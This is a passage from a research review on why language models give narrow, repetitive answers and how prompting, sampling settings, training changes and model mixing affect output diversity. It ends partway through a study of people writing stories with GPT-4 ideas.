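Stories that share an opening give a somewhat fairer comparison. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) collected stories beginning "Once upon a time" from the base and post-trained versions of eight models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Another model labelled each story's genre, location, main character and other features. The larger base models wrote more varied stories than the smaller ones, but this trend reversed among the post-trained models, which pretraining alone can't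 explain. The post-trained result agrees with the advantage of small models on NoveltyBench.

Springer and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning data directly, training models on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote stories with less varied topics. Enough narrow data can therefore narrow a model's output, an effect that an experiment with one added metaphor could not reveal. For open-ended tasks, the evidence best supports the view that pretraining makes some answers likely and fine-tuning on narrow examples causes most of the narrowing. Preference training then narrows the output further, and did so considerably in Tulu 3.

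### Whether the lost answers can be recovered

Narrowing matters less if a user can still get the other answers by asking for them. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this with everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose one side, then tested the models on new questions.

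The models soon chose the trained side almost every time. With more training, they stopped choosing the other side even when the prompt told them to. In most of these cases, they could no longer identify which answer matched the other view, so they were not simply refusing. Models that answered in their own words also lost the ability, but later.

Dierking and colleagues then gave the Llama 3.1 models a little extra training in matching answers to views. The models' success at following instructions to take either side rose from near zero to over 90 per cent, and they mostly kept their trained default. The similar wording of the matching questions and the instructions may have helped. But the quick recovery suggests that the models still had the underlying knowledge, even though a prompt could no longer bring it out.

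This training was deliberately one-sided, and ordinary post-training seems to narrow a model's range less. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, personas greatly widened the range of fitness products that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested, so prompting could still draw out many ideas that the model did not offer by default.

Part of the narrowing may also come from the chat template, the fixed set of markers that separates the user's text from the assistant's. In *The Price of Format* (2025), Yun and colleagues found that these templates themselves reduce diversity, a finding that Karouzos and colleagues and Fortier and colleagues both note. This fits the effect of "Sure! Happy to help." on base models, since the template and that phrase both indicate that an assistant is speaking. If the post-trained models receive a template and the base model does not, some of the difference in diversity between stages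 may come from the template rather than the training.

### Training that keeps more variety

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests whether fine-tuning on varied examples can widen a model's output, using people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Its score is the chance that two of a model's answers to a question agree, divided by the same chance for people from the same demographic group. Three of the four models started with median scores between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10 per cent of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could make answers less varied, and on one survey the score of the model that had started closest to the human level rose to 2.2 before it recovered. The method also needs a large sample of human answers to imitate, which is easier to find for multiple-choice questions than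 for new product ideas.

Springer and colleagues try instead to preserve the variety a model learns in pretraining. They add short labels to the pretraining text, such as its topic and location, and the model learns to write labels before it answers. Fine-tuning then teaches it how to answer given the labels, but not which labels to choose. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85 per cent of the gap in story diversity between the base model and an ordinary fine-tuned one, and accuracy on standard tests was almost unchanged. Most of the benefit disappeared when the pretraining text had no labels, so developers can't simply add the method to an existing model.

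Preference training can also reward variety directly. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes DivPO, which favours good answers that are rare among a model's samples, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. The gains from changing rewards can be modest, as they were when GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA. Methods that choose among a model's own answers also can't reward an idea that the model never produces. If fine-tuning has already made most good ideas very unlikely, few will appear in the samples.

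## Prompts that widen the spread

Anyone can change a prompt without needing a developer to retrain the model. The simplest change is to ask for several answers in a single prompt instead of sending the same prompt several times.

### Why a list can beat separate requests

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the typicality-bias theory, use jokes about coffee to explain why it helps to ask for a list. In their example, a model asked for one joke in each of five fresh sessions says every time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged, since that is the most likely single joke. But the most likely list of five jokes contains five different ones.

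The same reasoning applies to products. Suppose a model has collapsed completely, so that it always gives its most probable answer. If asked for one product in each of a hundred sessions, it proposes a laundry hamper every time. If asked for ten products at once, it still starts with the hamper, but lists in the training text rarely repeat an item, so the most probable second item is something else, perhaps a desk lamp. The model ends up listing ten different products, but it writes the same list in every session, so a hundred lists still contain only ten ideas.

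Real models are rarely this extreme, but some come close. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that 300 separate requests for one travel destination produced only two places. A single request for a set of destinations with probabilities produced 34 or 35, depending on the temperature. Zhang and colleagues tried 40 questions such as "Name a US state", each with at least 20 correct answers, and collected 100 answers per question from each of eight models. Asking for one answer at a time covered 10 per cent of the correct answers on average, and asking for lists of 20 covered 64 per cent.

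Asking for a list doesn't always make the output more varied. For each of a hundred poem prompts, the researchers collected 30 poems from GPT-4.1. The mean distance between the poems' embeddings was 0.106 whether the model wrote them in lists of five or in separate sessions. A model listing jokes has to find a new one each time, but it can write five poems in the same style and on the same theme without repeating itself.

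Separate lists also overlap. Claude 4 Sonnet covered 61 per cent of the correct answers to the 40 questions when it wrote five unconnected lists of 20 with probabilities attached, and 80 per cent when its earlier lists were in the context.

A list can also look more random than it is. The researchers asked models to roll an imaginary die 600 times, and the six numbers came up far more evenly in lists of five rolls than in separate requests. A model could produce this evenness just by avoiding repeats within each list, whereas five rolls of a real die are all different only about 9 per cent of the time.

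Lists also tend to lower quality. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, collected 50 answers per request from 18 open models, using real users' requests from WildChat. A reward model rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers' main score, diversity coverage, adds up the quality of all the different answers and divides it by the total for 50 different answers of top quality. These are the results for a model picked at random for each request:

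| | Different answers out of 50 | Average quality | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two at a time | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| As many as the model could think of | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Quality declined and became more variable further down each list. On another set of prompts, answers in lists were about two-thirds shorter than answers generated separately, which may explain some of the lower ratings.

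### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling asks the model for a list of responses with a numeric probability for each. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues recommend asks for five responses, sampled at random from the full distribution. Another version asks for responses from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10. Lowering this threshold made the answers more diverse, but apparently not by much. In a plot from an earlier draft of the paper, diversity stayed between about 24 and 27 per cent as the threshold fell from 0.9 to 0.001.

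In one more elaborate form of the method, the model reasons step by step before it writes the list. In another, the user stays in the same session and repeatedly asks for five more responses.

In theory, the method works because an ordinary list treats its items as equally likely, while a list with probabilities can reproduce the distribution that the model learned in pretraining. The proof shows only that this is possible, and it assumes that the model writes accurate probabilities and that the user picks answers according to them. One result suggests that the probabilities contain information. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for US states, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public collection of training text.

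The main tests covered poems, stories and jokes, with a hundred prompts for each and 30 answers per prompt, written five at a time where the method used lists. The nine or ten models per task included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The table gives the mean cosine distance between answers as a percentage, averaged over the models:

| | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
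| Separate requests | 11.4 | 22.3 | 30.0 |
| Asking for another, earlier answers in view | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Plain list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 57.5 |
| Verbalized sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Verbalized sampling after reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |
| Verbalized sampling, asking for five more | 23.2 | 36.0 | 62.8 |

Verbalized sampling roughly doubled the diversity of poems and jokes compared with separate requests. But asking for a plain list achieved much of the gain from verbalized sampling: 59 per cent for stories, 66 per cent for poems and 85 per cent for jokes. On the 40 factual questions, it achieved about 95 per cent of the gain in coverage. These figures are averages, and the results differed between models. OpenAI's o3 wrote slightly more varied poems with a plain list than with the standard version of verbalized sampling.

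The researchers also had people rate pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), using one model per task:

| | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate requests | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Plain list | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Verbalized sampling | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list again accounted for nearly all the improvement. For stories, it made almost no difference, and the improvement came when the prompt also asked for probabilities. These ratings are the best evidence that verbalized sampling does more than asking for a list, but there were only 30 pairs per method for each task, and most pairs had just one rater.

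Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality, which the raters did not assess. Stories averaged 59.7 out of 100 for separate requests, 56.9 for plain lists and 56.5 for verbalized sampling, so most of the drop came with asking for a list. For poems and jokes, verbalized sampling lowered quality by only about one point. But the judge also scored its own poems, which improved by 9 points, more than any other model's. Without them, average poem quality would have fallen by about 2 points. Asking for five more in the same session gave better results, averaging 59.0 for stories and 66.4 for poems, compared with 61.9 for poems from separate requests.

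### Whether stronger models gain more

Zhang and colleagues report that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. They compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their detailed results show this trend only for poems. These are the gains from the standard version over separate requests, in percentage points:

| | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
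|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.6 | 10.2 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 12.4 | 37.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.8 | 11.2 | 36.8 |

Even for poems, the trend in this version comes entirely from the Gemini models. When the models reasoned first, both larger ones gained more than the smaller ones on poems, but not on stories. Larger models had a more consistent advantage in quality, which fell less than it did for smaller models. On stories, verbalized sampling lowered GPT-4.1 mini's quality by 6.7 points and did not lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

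Another experiment suggests that verbalized sampling can recover some of the diversity that a model loses in post-training. The researchers collected poems from Tulu 3 70B after each training stage. When they requested each poem separately, diversity fell from 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 10.8 per cent after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 per cent throughout, compared with 45.4 per cent for the base model. DPO had made many possible poems much less likely in response to an ordinary request, but the model could still write them when prompted differently.

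In simulated conversations about donating to charity, the method also brought the distribution of donations closer to that of real people, although it hardly improved predictions of what each person would give. Models fine-tuned on mathematics problems written with verbalized sampling solved 36.1 per cent of test problems, compared with 34.3 per cent when the training problems came from plain lists and 30.6 per cent when they came from separate requests. Factual accuracy was about the same, and models still refused over 97 per cent of harmful requests.

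### Whether the stated probabilities matter

Liu and colleagues left verbalized sampling out of their main experiments because it did no better than asking for every answer the model could think of. They compared the two on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, placing the instructions either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. The table gives diversity coverage after 100 answers to open-ended requests. Here 100 per cent would take 200 different answers of top quality:

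| | Without probabilities | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, user's message | 16.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama, system prompt | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 16.5% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The versions in the user's message are the cleaner test of requesting a probability with each answer, because they included no other instruction about sampling. They lowered coverage for both models. The system prompt versions, which also included an instruction to sample at random from the full distribution, hardly changed coverage. Results were mixed on simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week. Verbalized sampling in the system prompt raised Llama's coverage after 100 answers from 83 to 89 per cent, but in the user's message it lowered GPT-4o's from 93 to 87 per cent.

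This test covered only two older models and did not estimate chance variation. Diversity coverage also combines variety with quality, so it can fall without the ideas becoming more alike. The most important difference from the original experiments is probably the length of the list. An instruction to sample from the distribution may affect whether a model includes unusual jokes when it has room for only five, but a model told to list everything has to reach the unusual answers anyway.

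The original experiments give little reason to think that the stated probabilities themselves increase diversity. For poems, stories and jokes, the researchers scored all the answers and ignored their probabilities. In the donation conversations, which needed one reply at each turn, picking a reply at random matched the human distribution better than picking according to the stated probabilities, though the number of candidate replies also differed between these two conditions. Asking for a "percentage" or a "confidence" instead of a probability also raised diversity.

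Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking for a list. Any further benefit of verbalized sampling in short creative lists could come from asking for probabilities or from the instruction to sample at random. Separating the two would require a test that gives a model the same instruction and asks for five answers without probabilities.

### Rewording the request

A different wording can also change where a session starts. Schaeffer and colleagues compared a plain request for a metaphor with five rewordings, on 12 topics and 15 models, collecting 50 answers from each model in separate sessions. The rewordings asked for:

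- a creative metaphor
- an original, memorable one that avoided clichés
- one inspired by an unexpected domain, with "bonus points" for originality
- one written as a poet known for startling imagery
- one different from the metaphor that most language models would produce

The researchers chose these wordings before seeing any results. Their main score is effective rank, which resembles the Vendi score but first subtracts the average embedding. All five rewordings raised the average score. The poet prompt raised it most, from 17.4 to 28.9 for a single model's answers and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all the models' answers together.

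The rewordings mainly made each model's separate sessions more varied, and did much less to make models differ from one another. With the poet prompt, the effective rank of the 15 models' average answers rose only from 6.5 to 8.1. Measured by Rao's quadratic entropy, those average answers moved slightly closer together under four of the five rewordings.

The evidence that the answers contained more ideas is weaker. Claude Fable 5 labelled the main idea in each of 100 answers per topic for the plain prompt and two of the rewordings. Among the answers it could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 0.48 with the plain prompt to 0.34 with the poet prompt and 0.35 with the instruction to avoid what other models would say. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0 with either rewording, but this increase was not statistically significant.

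The counting rule may hide a larger increase. An idea counted only if at least 10 of the 100 answers expressed it, so no topic could have more than ten. The share of answers that fitted none of these ideas rose from 0.20 to between 0.39 and 0.45. If each of those answers expressed a different idea, the effective number of ideas would have risen from about 8 to roughly 20. If they were mostly muddled or hard to label, there may have been no increase. The researchers did not test quality, so we can't tell from the scores which is closer.

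Other tests of rewording have been less encouraging. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a system prompt asking for novelty had only a marginal effect on NoveltyBench. GPT-4's lists of products for students became more alike when the prompt asked for "diverse and bold" ideas. A reworded prompt may also just replace one common answer with another, as when models asked for an unusual fruit mostly chose durian or rambutan.

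### Asking again and pooling different prompts

Another approach is to show a model its earlier answers and ask for another. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this worked as well as a plain list for jokes but less well for poems and stories. On the 40 factual questions, it covered 51 per cent of the correct answers, compared with 64 per cent for lists. Claude 4 Sonnet did especially badly, covering 20 per cent this way and 60 per cent with lists, so showing a model its earlier answers does not guarantee that it will avoid repeating them. However, this approach avoided the loss of quality. Stories averaged 60.3, slightly above the 59.7 for separate requests.

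All these methods use the same prompt in every session. Another approach is to send different prompts and pool the answers. Suppose one prompt leads a model to propose a hamper, a lamp, a blender and a bicycle lock with probabilities of 64, 27, 8 and 1 per cent, and a second prompt reverses those probabilities. Two answers to the same prompt will match 49 per cent of the time, but two answers drawn at random from an equal mixture will match only 27 per cent of the time. If both prompts gave the same probabilities, pooling would not reduce the matches.

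Giving each session its own persona works this way. Adding random seed words to the prompt should work only if the words lead the model to different ideas. In Terwiesch and colleagues' tests, random Shakespeare sonnets, a similar kind of cue, increased the variety of student products far less than random design constraints did. A word such as "envelope" might therefore add little variety by itself, while requiring the product to fit in an envelope rules out most of the usual answers.

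Liu and colleagues list prompting in several languages among the ways to widen output. It could help if a model's most common answers differ from one language to another. Embeddings also reflect the language of a text, so anyone using them to measure the effect should first translate the answers into one language.

### What the methods cost

Suppose someone wants 30 product ideas of 80 tokens each, and the request takes 100 tokens. The ideas come to 2,400 tokens of output with any method. Separate requests add 3,000 tokens of input, and six lists of five add only 600. Asking for one idea at a time in a single session costs far more, because each request includes all the earlier ideas. For n ideas of a tokens each and a request of p tokens, the input comes to about

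np + a × n(n − 1)/2

or nearly 38,000 tokens in this example, although many providers charge less for text that the model has already processed. Verbalized sampling adds a few tokens per idea for the probabilities, and more if the model reasons first. It also becomes expensive for anyone who keeps only one answer from each list of five, since the other four cost just as much to write.

| Method | What it changes | Extra tokens | Quality |
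|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | Later ideas | Fewer than separate requests | Often lower, especially late in the list |
| Asking for another | Later ideas | Many, growing with the square of the number of ideas | About the same as separate requests |
| Verbalized sampling | Later ideas, and perhaps how unusual they are | A few per idea, more with reasoning | Similar to a plain list |
| Draft-and-revise | Later ideas, sometimes the first as well | Two rounds of short titles | Not rated in the tests on fitness products |
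| One reworded prompt | Starting point and wording | Almost none | Not tested for the five rewordings |
| A different persona or constraint in each session | Starting point | A short description per session | Little tested |

The loss of quality matters most to someone who wants a single outstanding idea. In Liu and colleagues' results, long lists raised the number of different answers from about 14 to 28. If each answer's quality were an independent draw from a normal distribution, the extra answers would raise the expected quality of the best one by about 0.3 standard deviations. But average quality fell by 1.2 points, or 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, judging by the spread of scores they report for individual models. By this rough calculation, the best answer from the lists would be slightly worse than the best from separate requests, unless the more variable quality late in a list produced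 a few exceptional answers.

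## Sampling settings and combinations of models

Raising the temperature looks like an obvious remedy for narrow output, since it makes a model's probabilities more even. In the earlier example, a preference for familiar text sharpened the probabilities of four equally good products to 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

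p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) ÷ Σ p(z)^(1/T)

At T = 3 this gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the probabilities the products had before the sharpening. But no temperature changes their order, so the laundry hamper remains the most common product.

### What temperature does to each token

In practice the software applies temperature to each token, not to whole answers. Suppose a product name takes two tokens. The first token determines the product, and the four sensible choices share 99 per cent of the probability in the proportions above. The second token completes the name, and the only correct completion has a probability of 99 per cent. At both steps, a thousand nonsensical tokens share the remaining 1 per cent equally.

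| Temperature | First token sensible | Second token correct | Both | Hampers among the sensible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 68% | 51% | 53% |
| 3 | 9% | 4% | 0.4% | 40% |

A temperature of 3 restores the original balance among the sensible answers, but only one answer in 250 is sensible, because there are a thousand nonsensical tokens, even though each is still unlikely. At the second step, a higher temperature only adds errors, because there is one good completion and so no variety to gain. Many tokens in a product description are like this. If the name had ten tokens, nine of them like the second one here, about 90 per cent of answers would be free of errors at a temperature of 1 and about 2 per cent at 1.5.

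Real models usually give nonsense less probability than this, so their output stays coherent at somewhat higher temperatures. But some of the extra randomness changes only the wording of an idea, for example from "collapsible" to "foldable".

### Experiments with temperature and top-p

Deng and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature in their fitness-product task and changed nothing else. Going from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of category combinations in 990 ideas from 89 to 97, and the number of categories from 22 to 23. This closed only about 7 per cent of the gap between the model and people in the number of combinations, whereas ordinary personas had closed nearly all of it. At 2.0, so much of the output was garbled that the researchers could not label it reliably.

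Ma and colleagues tested more settings on GPT-4, an older model, with their five engineering design problems. They combined temperatures of 0, 1 and 2 with top-p values of 0, 0.5 and 1, but dropped the combination of temperature 2 and top-p 1 because its output was incoherent. Diversity did not rise steadily with either setting. OpenAI's default of 1 for both gave the most varied solutions.

This is limited evidence against temperature, because five of the eight settings had essentially no randomness. At a temperature of 0 the software always takes the likeliest token, and a top-p of 0 leaves only that token to choose from. Only one of the other three settings allowed every token to be chosen. Each set of solutions also came from a single session, and temperature might increase variety more between separate sessions.

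With many newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, users can't change the temperature anyway.

### Min-p sampling

Min-p sampling is an attempt to make high temperatures usable. It drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction, m, of the top token's:

keep token v if p(v) ≥ m × p_max

With m at 0.1, the cut-off is 0.09 when the top token has a probability of 0.9, and 0.005 when its probability is 0.05. The filter is therefore stricter when the model strongly favours one token than when many are plausible.

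In the two-step example, min-p at a temperature of 3 removes all the nonsense and leaves the four products at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1.5, it also removes the bicycle lock, which is only a sixteenth as likely as the hamper. If the software filters before it applies the temperature, min-p removes the lock at any temperature, because the lock is initially only 1/64 as likely as the hamper.

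Jiang and colleagues tried min-p in their study of repeated prompts, with m at 0.1 and a temperature of 2. In that run, 61.2 per cent of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8, although fewer pairs exceeded 0.9 than at ordinary settings. They concluded that a more general solution would have to come from training, so that users would not need to adjust anything.

Min-p may not increase diversity. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-analysed the human ratings collected by the team that introduced the method. Participants had rated the quality and diversity of text from min-p, top-p and plain temperature sampling at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. The original paper had left out the scores for plain sampling, which made up a third of the total.

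The re-analysis compared min-p with each alternative at each temperature, in twelve tests. Min-p did significantly better in five of them at the usual 5 per cent level. Only one of these results, for quality rather than diversity, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In a second human study by the min-p team, min-p beat the alternatives only in conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere. Someone who wanted the best and most varied stories would choose a lower temperature, where min-p had no clear advantage.

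The ratings don't establish that min-p increases diversity, but they don't rule it out. All twelve differences in the first study favoured min-p, which would fit a small advantage, although the tests used the same participants and so are not independent.

The other objection is to the inference that training must change. In their 2026 paper on the "hivemind", Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the failure of one sampler does not show that other changes during generation, such as a different prompt, would also fail. Jiang and colleagues also did not show that any change in training would reduce the similarity. A company could add a better prompt behind the scenes, so users need not do any extra work. The two critiques share two authors, so they are not independent, but this objection holds whether or not min-p works.

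### Calibration as the bottleneck

Min-p succeeds in the two-step example because every sensible token is far more likely than every nonsensical one. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, tested whether real models are like this. They call a token valid if at least one acceptable answer can follow from it, and they define two kinds of calibration:

- **Order calibration:** every valid token is at least as likely as every invalid one.
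- **Shape calibration:** each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that can follow from it.

The two-step example has the first but not the second. If the four products are the only valid answers, a model with perfect shape calibration would give each a probability of 0.25. This standard treats all valid answers as equally desirable and, like MARA, counts texts rather than ideas.

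To test order calibration, the researchers stopped a model partway through a text, forced it to continue with a particular token, and let it finish with the most likely tokens. Another model then judged the result. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B began a story with "In". The top-ranked next token, "2045", led to a good story about the last library. The token ranked 507th turned the opening into "Inebriated by the scent of rain on hot asphalt" and also got full marks, as did "Darth", ranked 35,007th. But the token ranked 208th, higher than both of these, produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did."

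Good and bad openings are therefore mixed together far down the ranking. Top-p, min-p and top-k, which keeps the k most likely tokens, all cut off the ranking at some point, and any cutoff excludes some good tokens or admits some bad ones. Larger models did only slightly better on this measure.

The judge's errors make the mixing look worse than it is. Its verdicts matched human labels about 81 per cent of the time, and random errors would produce apparent failures throughout even a perfectly ordered ranking. The examples above are clear without a judge, but the measured size of the problem is less certain.

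The researchers also estimated how much diversity the cut-offs lose. For the first two tokens of the text, they let the model draw only from tokens judged valid, then had it continue normally. They compared this with ordinary methods, choosing for each the temperature and cut-off that gave the most diversity while keeping at least 80 per cent of the output valid:

| Method | Mean cosine distance | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
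|---|---|---|
| Only valid tokens, for two steps | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No filter | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Changing just two tokens gave the most varied output, so the choice of opening matters a great deal. But the margin over top-k is small compared with the reported spreads of 0.11 to 0.15 in the distances. The procedure also appears to have drawn evenly from the valid tokens at the first step, which would correct some of the shape problem as well as the order problem, so the whole gain can't be attributed to better ordering.

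The losses from filtering tokens compound with each step. If a filter keeps 90 per cent of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only 12 per cent of the valid answers remain reachable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove more generally that when enough steps force a trade-off between keeping good tokens and excluding bad ones, any cut-off that keeps nearly all output valid leaves an exponentially shrinking share of the possible answers reachable.

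Their second theorem shows that temperature has a similar cost even when the order is perfect. They measure diversity as the effective number of valid answers divided by the total number. If each token is less likely than the one above it by a constant factor, and the output must be valid with probability at least 1 − ε, then

diversity ≤ e^(−m c(ε))

where m is the number of steps with more than one valid token. As ε approaches zero, c(ε) approaches ln 2, so each such step at least halves the limit on diversity. With ten of them, the model would effectively use less than a thousandth of the valid answers. Real distributions don't follow the assumed pattern exactly, so this explains how the loss can arise but doesn't predict its size.

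Simple tasks with known answers help separate the two problems. When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a random US state, a filter given only the number of valid tokens at each step achieved full validity and diversity once the temperature was high enough. The valid tokens were all at the top of the ranking, and the ordinary filters had cut the ranking in the wrong place. When models had to produce random digits whose sum was restricted, even this filter did not achieve both, because valid and invalid tokens were mixed together in the ranking.

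*Sampling More, Getting Less* offers no new sampling method and doesn't identify which stage of training causes the poor calibration. The limit it finds applies to any filter based on token rank, but not in the same way to prompts, because a prompt changes the probabilities themselves. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* also argues that adjusting token probabilities is not enough, but it studies models that get stuck in loops within one long text.

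### Choosing a model for each request

Two models that each favor a narrow range of answers might favor different ones. Liu and colleagues tested this with the 18 open models they had used to compare list prompts. They again scored sets of 50 answers by diversity coverage, which combines variety with quality.

The best single model on average was the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which scored 23.8 per cent. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 19.8 and 21.1 per cent. OLMo 2 won by giving many different answers of mediocre quality. It gave 42.6 different answers out of 50, with an average quality of 3.0 out of 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 24.2 with an average quality of 5.0. Someone looking for one excellent idea might well prefer Claude's list.

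No model was best for every request. Picking the highest-scoring model each time would have raised coverage to 33.0 per cent, but that requires running all 18 models on every request. The researchers trained a router, a small program that predicts from the request which model will do best. Using the router gave coverage of 26.3 per cent, which closed about a quarter of the gap between the best single model and picking the best model each time. Some of the remaining gap may be impossible to close, because the top score among 18 models is partly luck.

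On a separate set of prompts, letting the router choose one model was not significantly better than always using the same one. Letting it choose two models and taking 25 answers from each worked better on those prompts, scoring 42.2 per cent against 38.3 per cent for a fixed pair.

### Mixing models and why agreement limits the gain

A router that sends each request to one model takes advantage of differences in skill, but it doesn't combine the models' ideas. On the main set of requests, combining two models raised the router's coverage only from 26.3 to 26.7 per cent. In a smaller test with ten requests, Liu and colleagues mixed up to 18 models and kept the total at 50 answers:

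| Models in the mix | Best models for each request | Models picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.4% | 20.9% |
| 2 | 36.1% | 21.9% |
| 5 | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| 10 | 33.4% | 24.3% |
| 18 | 24.3% | 24.3% |

Combining more than two models didn't help when the models were well chosen. When they were chosen at random, adding models raised coverage, but most of the eventual gain came from higher quality rather than more variety. The number of different answers rose from 35.9 with one model to 39.1 with five, then fell to 36.6 with all 18. Quality probably rose because each model supplied only the first few answers of its list, which tend to be the best. Those early answers are also likely to be the most common, so different models may repeat each other more.

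The reasoning about pooled prompts also applies to pooled models, and it shows why agreement matters. Let w be the chance that two separate answers from the same model match, and b the chance that answers from two different models match. If M models contribute equally to a large pool, the chance that two answers from it match is

(1/M) × w + (1 − 1/M) × b

Suppose w, the chance that two ideas from the same model match, is 0.49, as for the sharpened product probabilities, and b, the chance that two ideas from different models match, is 0.35. The effective number of ideas, which is one divided by the overall chance of a match, rises from 2.0 with one model to 2.4 with two and 2.8 with sixteen. Adding more models cannot raise it above 2.9.

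Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, measured how much combining models increases diversity on a task with several defensible answers. They asked 16 models from ten families for professional readings of 15 invented psychotherapy cases. Across 450 rounds, the 16 models' readings had an average Vendi score of 1.69, compared with 1.43 for repeated readings from a single model. Using 16 models instead of one therefore added only about a quarter to the effective number of distinct readings.

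The title overstates the agreement, though. Readings of one case in one fixed format have similar embeddings even when their conclusions differ. Each model also had to choose among ten therapeutic frameworks. The average score was 1.70 in the quarter of rounds where the models agreed least on the framework, and 1.64 in the quarter where they agreed most. Because the score hardly changes when the frameworks do, it is a poor count of distinct readings. The small gap between 1.69 and 1.43 is more informative than either number alone, but it may also miss differences in substance. The temperature was also low, at 0.4, which would have reduced the variety within each model.

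Which model wrote a reading still explained 47 per cent of the variation in how much the reading differed from the others in its round. But model size had no consistent effect, and which model was most unusual changed when the researchers changed the group. Choosing models of different sizes from different makers does not guarantee different ideas, so a team that wants a varied mix would have to test its candidates together on its own task.

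### Selecting after generation

Another option is to generate more ideas than needed and keep a varied subset. Liu and colleagues describe a method from document search, maximal marginal relevance, that does this one item at a time. In a common form, the next idea is the one with the highest value of

λ × quality(i) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity of i to any idea already chosen)

where λ sets the balance between quality and difference. They suggest combining this with a router but did not test it.

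Selection can remove near-duplicates, but it can't supply an idea that the model never wrote. The bicycle lock, which has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any one answer, would probably be missing from 50 separate answers. A pool of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including it, but the model would have to write six times as much, even if the user reads only ten of the ideas.

Choosing only for difference would also favour garbled or irrelevant answers, since these tend to be unlike all the others. The quality term guards against this only if the judge can tell an unusual good idea from a bad one. If similarity is measured with embeddings, selection may also favour answers that differ only in style. Selection should therefore work best on a pool that already contains varied ideas, such as one from sessions with different personas.

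## What happens when people use the models' ideas

If a model suggests a laundry hamper to every student in a class, the class's products become less varied only if the students take the suggestion. They might instead ignore it or use it as a starting point for something quite different. To find out what people do, researchers compare work that people produce with and without a model's help.

These studies measure similarity of wording, ideas and topics, which are easy to confuse. Students' wording is similar if they describe different products in the same phrases. Their ideas are similar if they propose the same hamper in different words. Their topics are similar if they all design things for storage and none for cooking or sleep.

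### Short stories with AI suggestions

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. A random third worked alone. Another third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. They could not copy and paste the ideas. Nearly nine in ten of those who could ask for ideas did so. Another 600 people then rated the stories from 1 to 9, without knowing which writers had help.

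The table shows how the stories differed from those of people who worked alone. A story was "useful" if it suited its readers and could become a publishable book.

| | One idea available | Up to five available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

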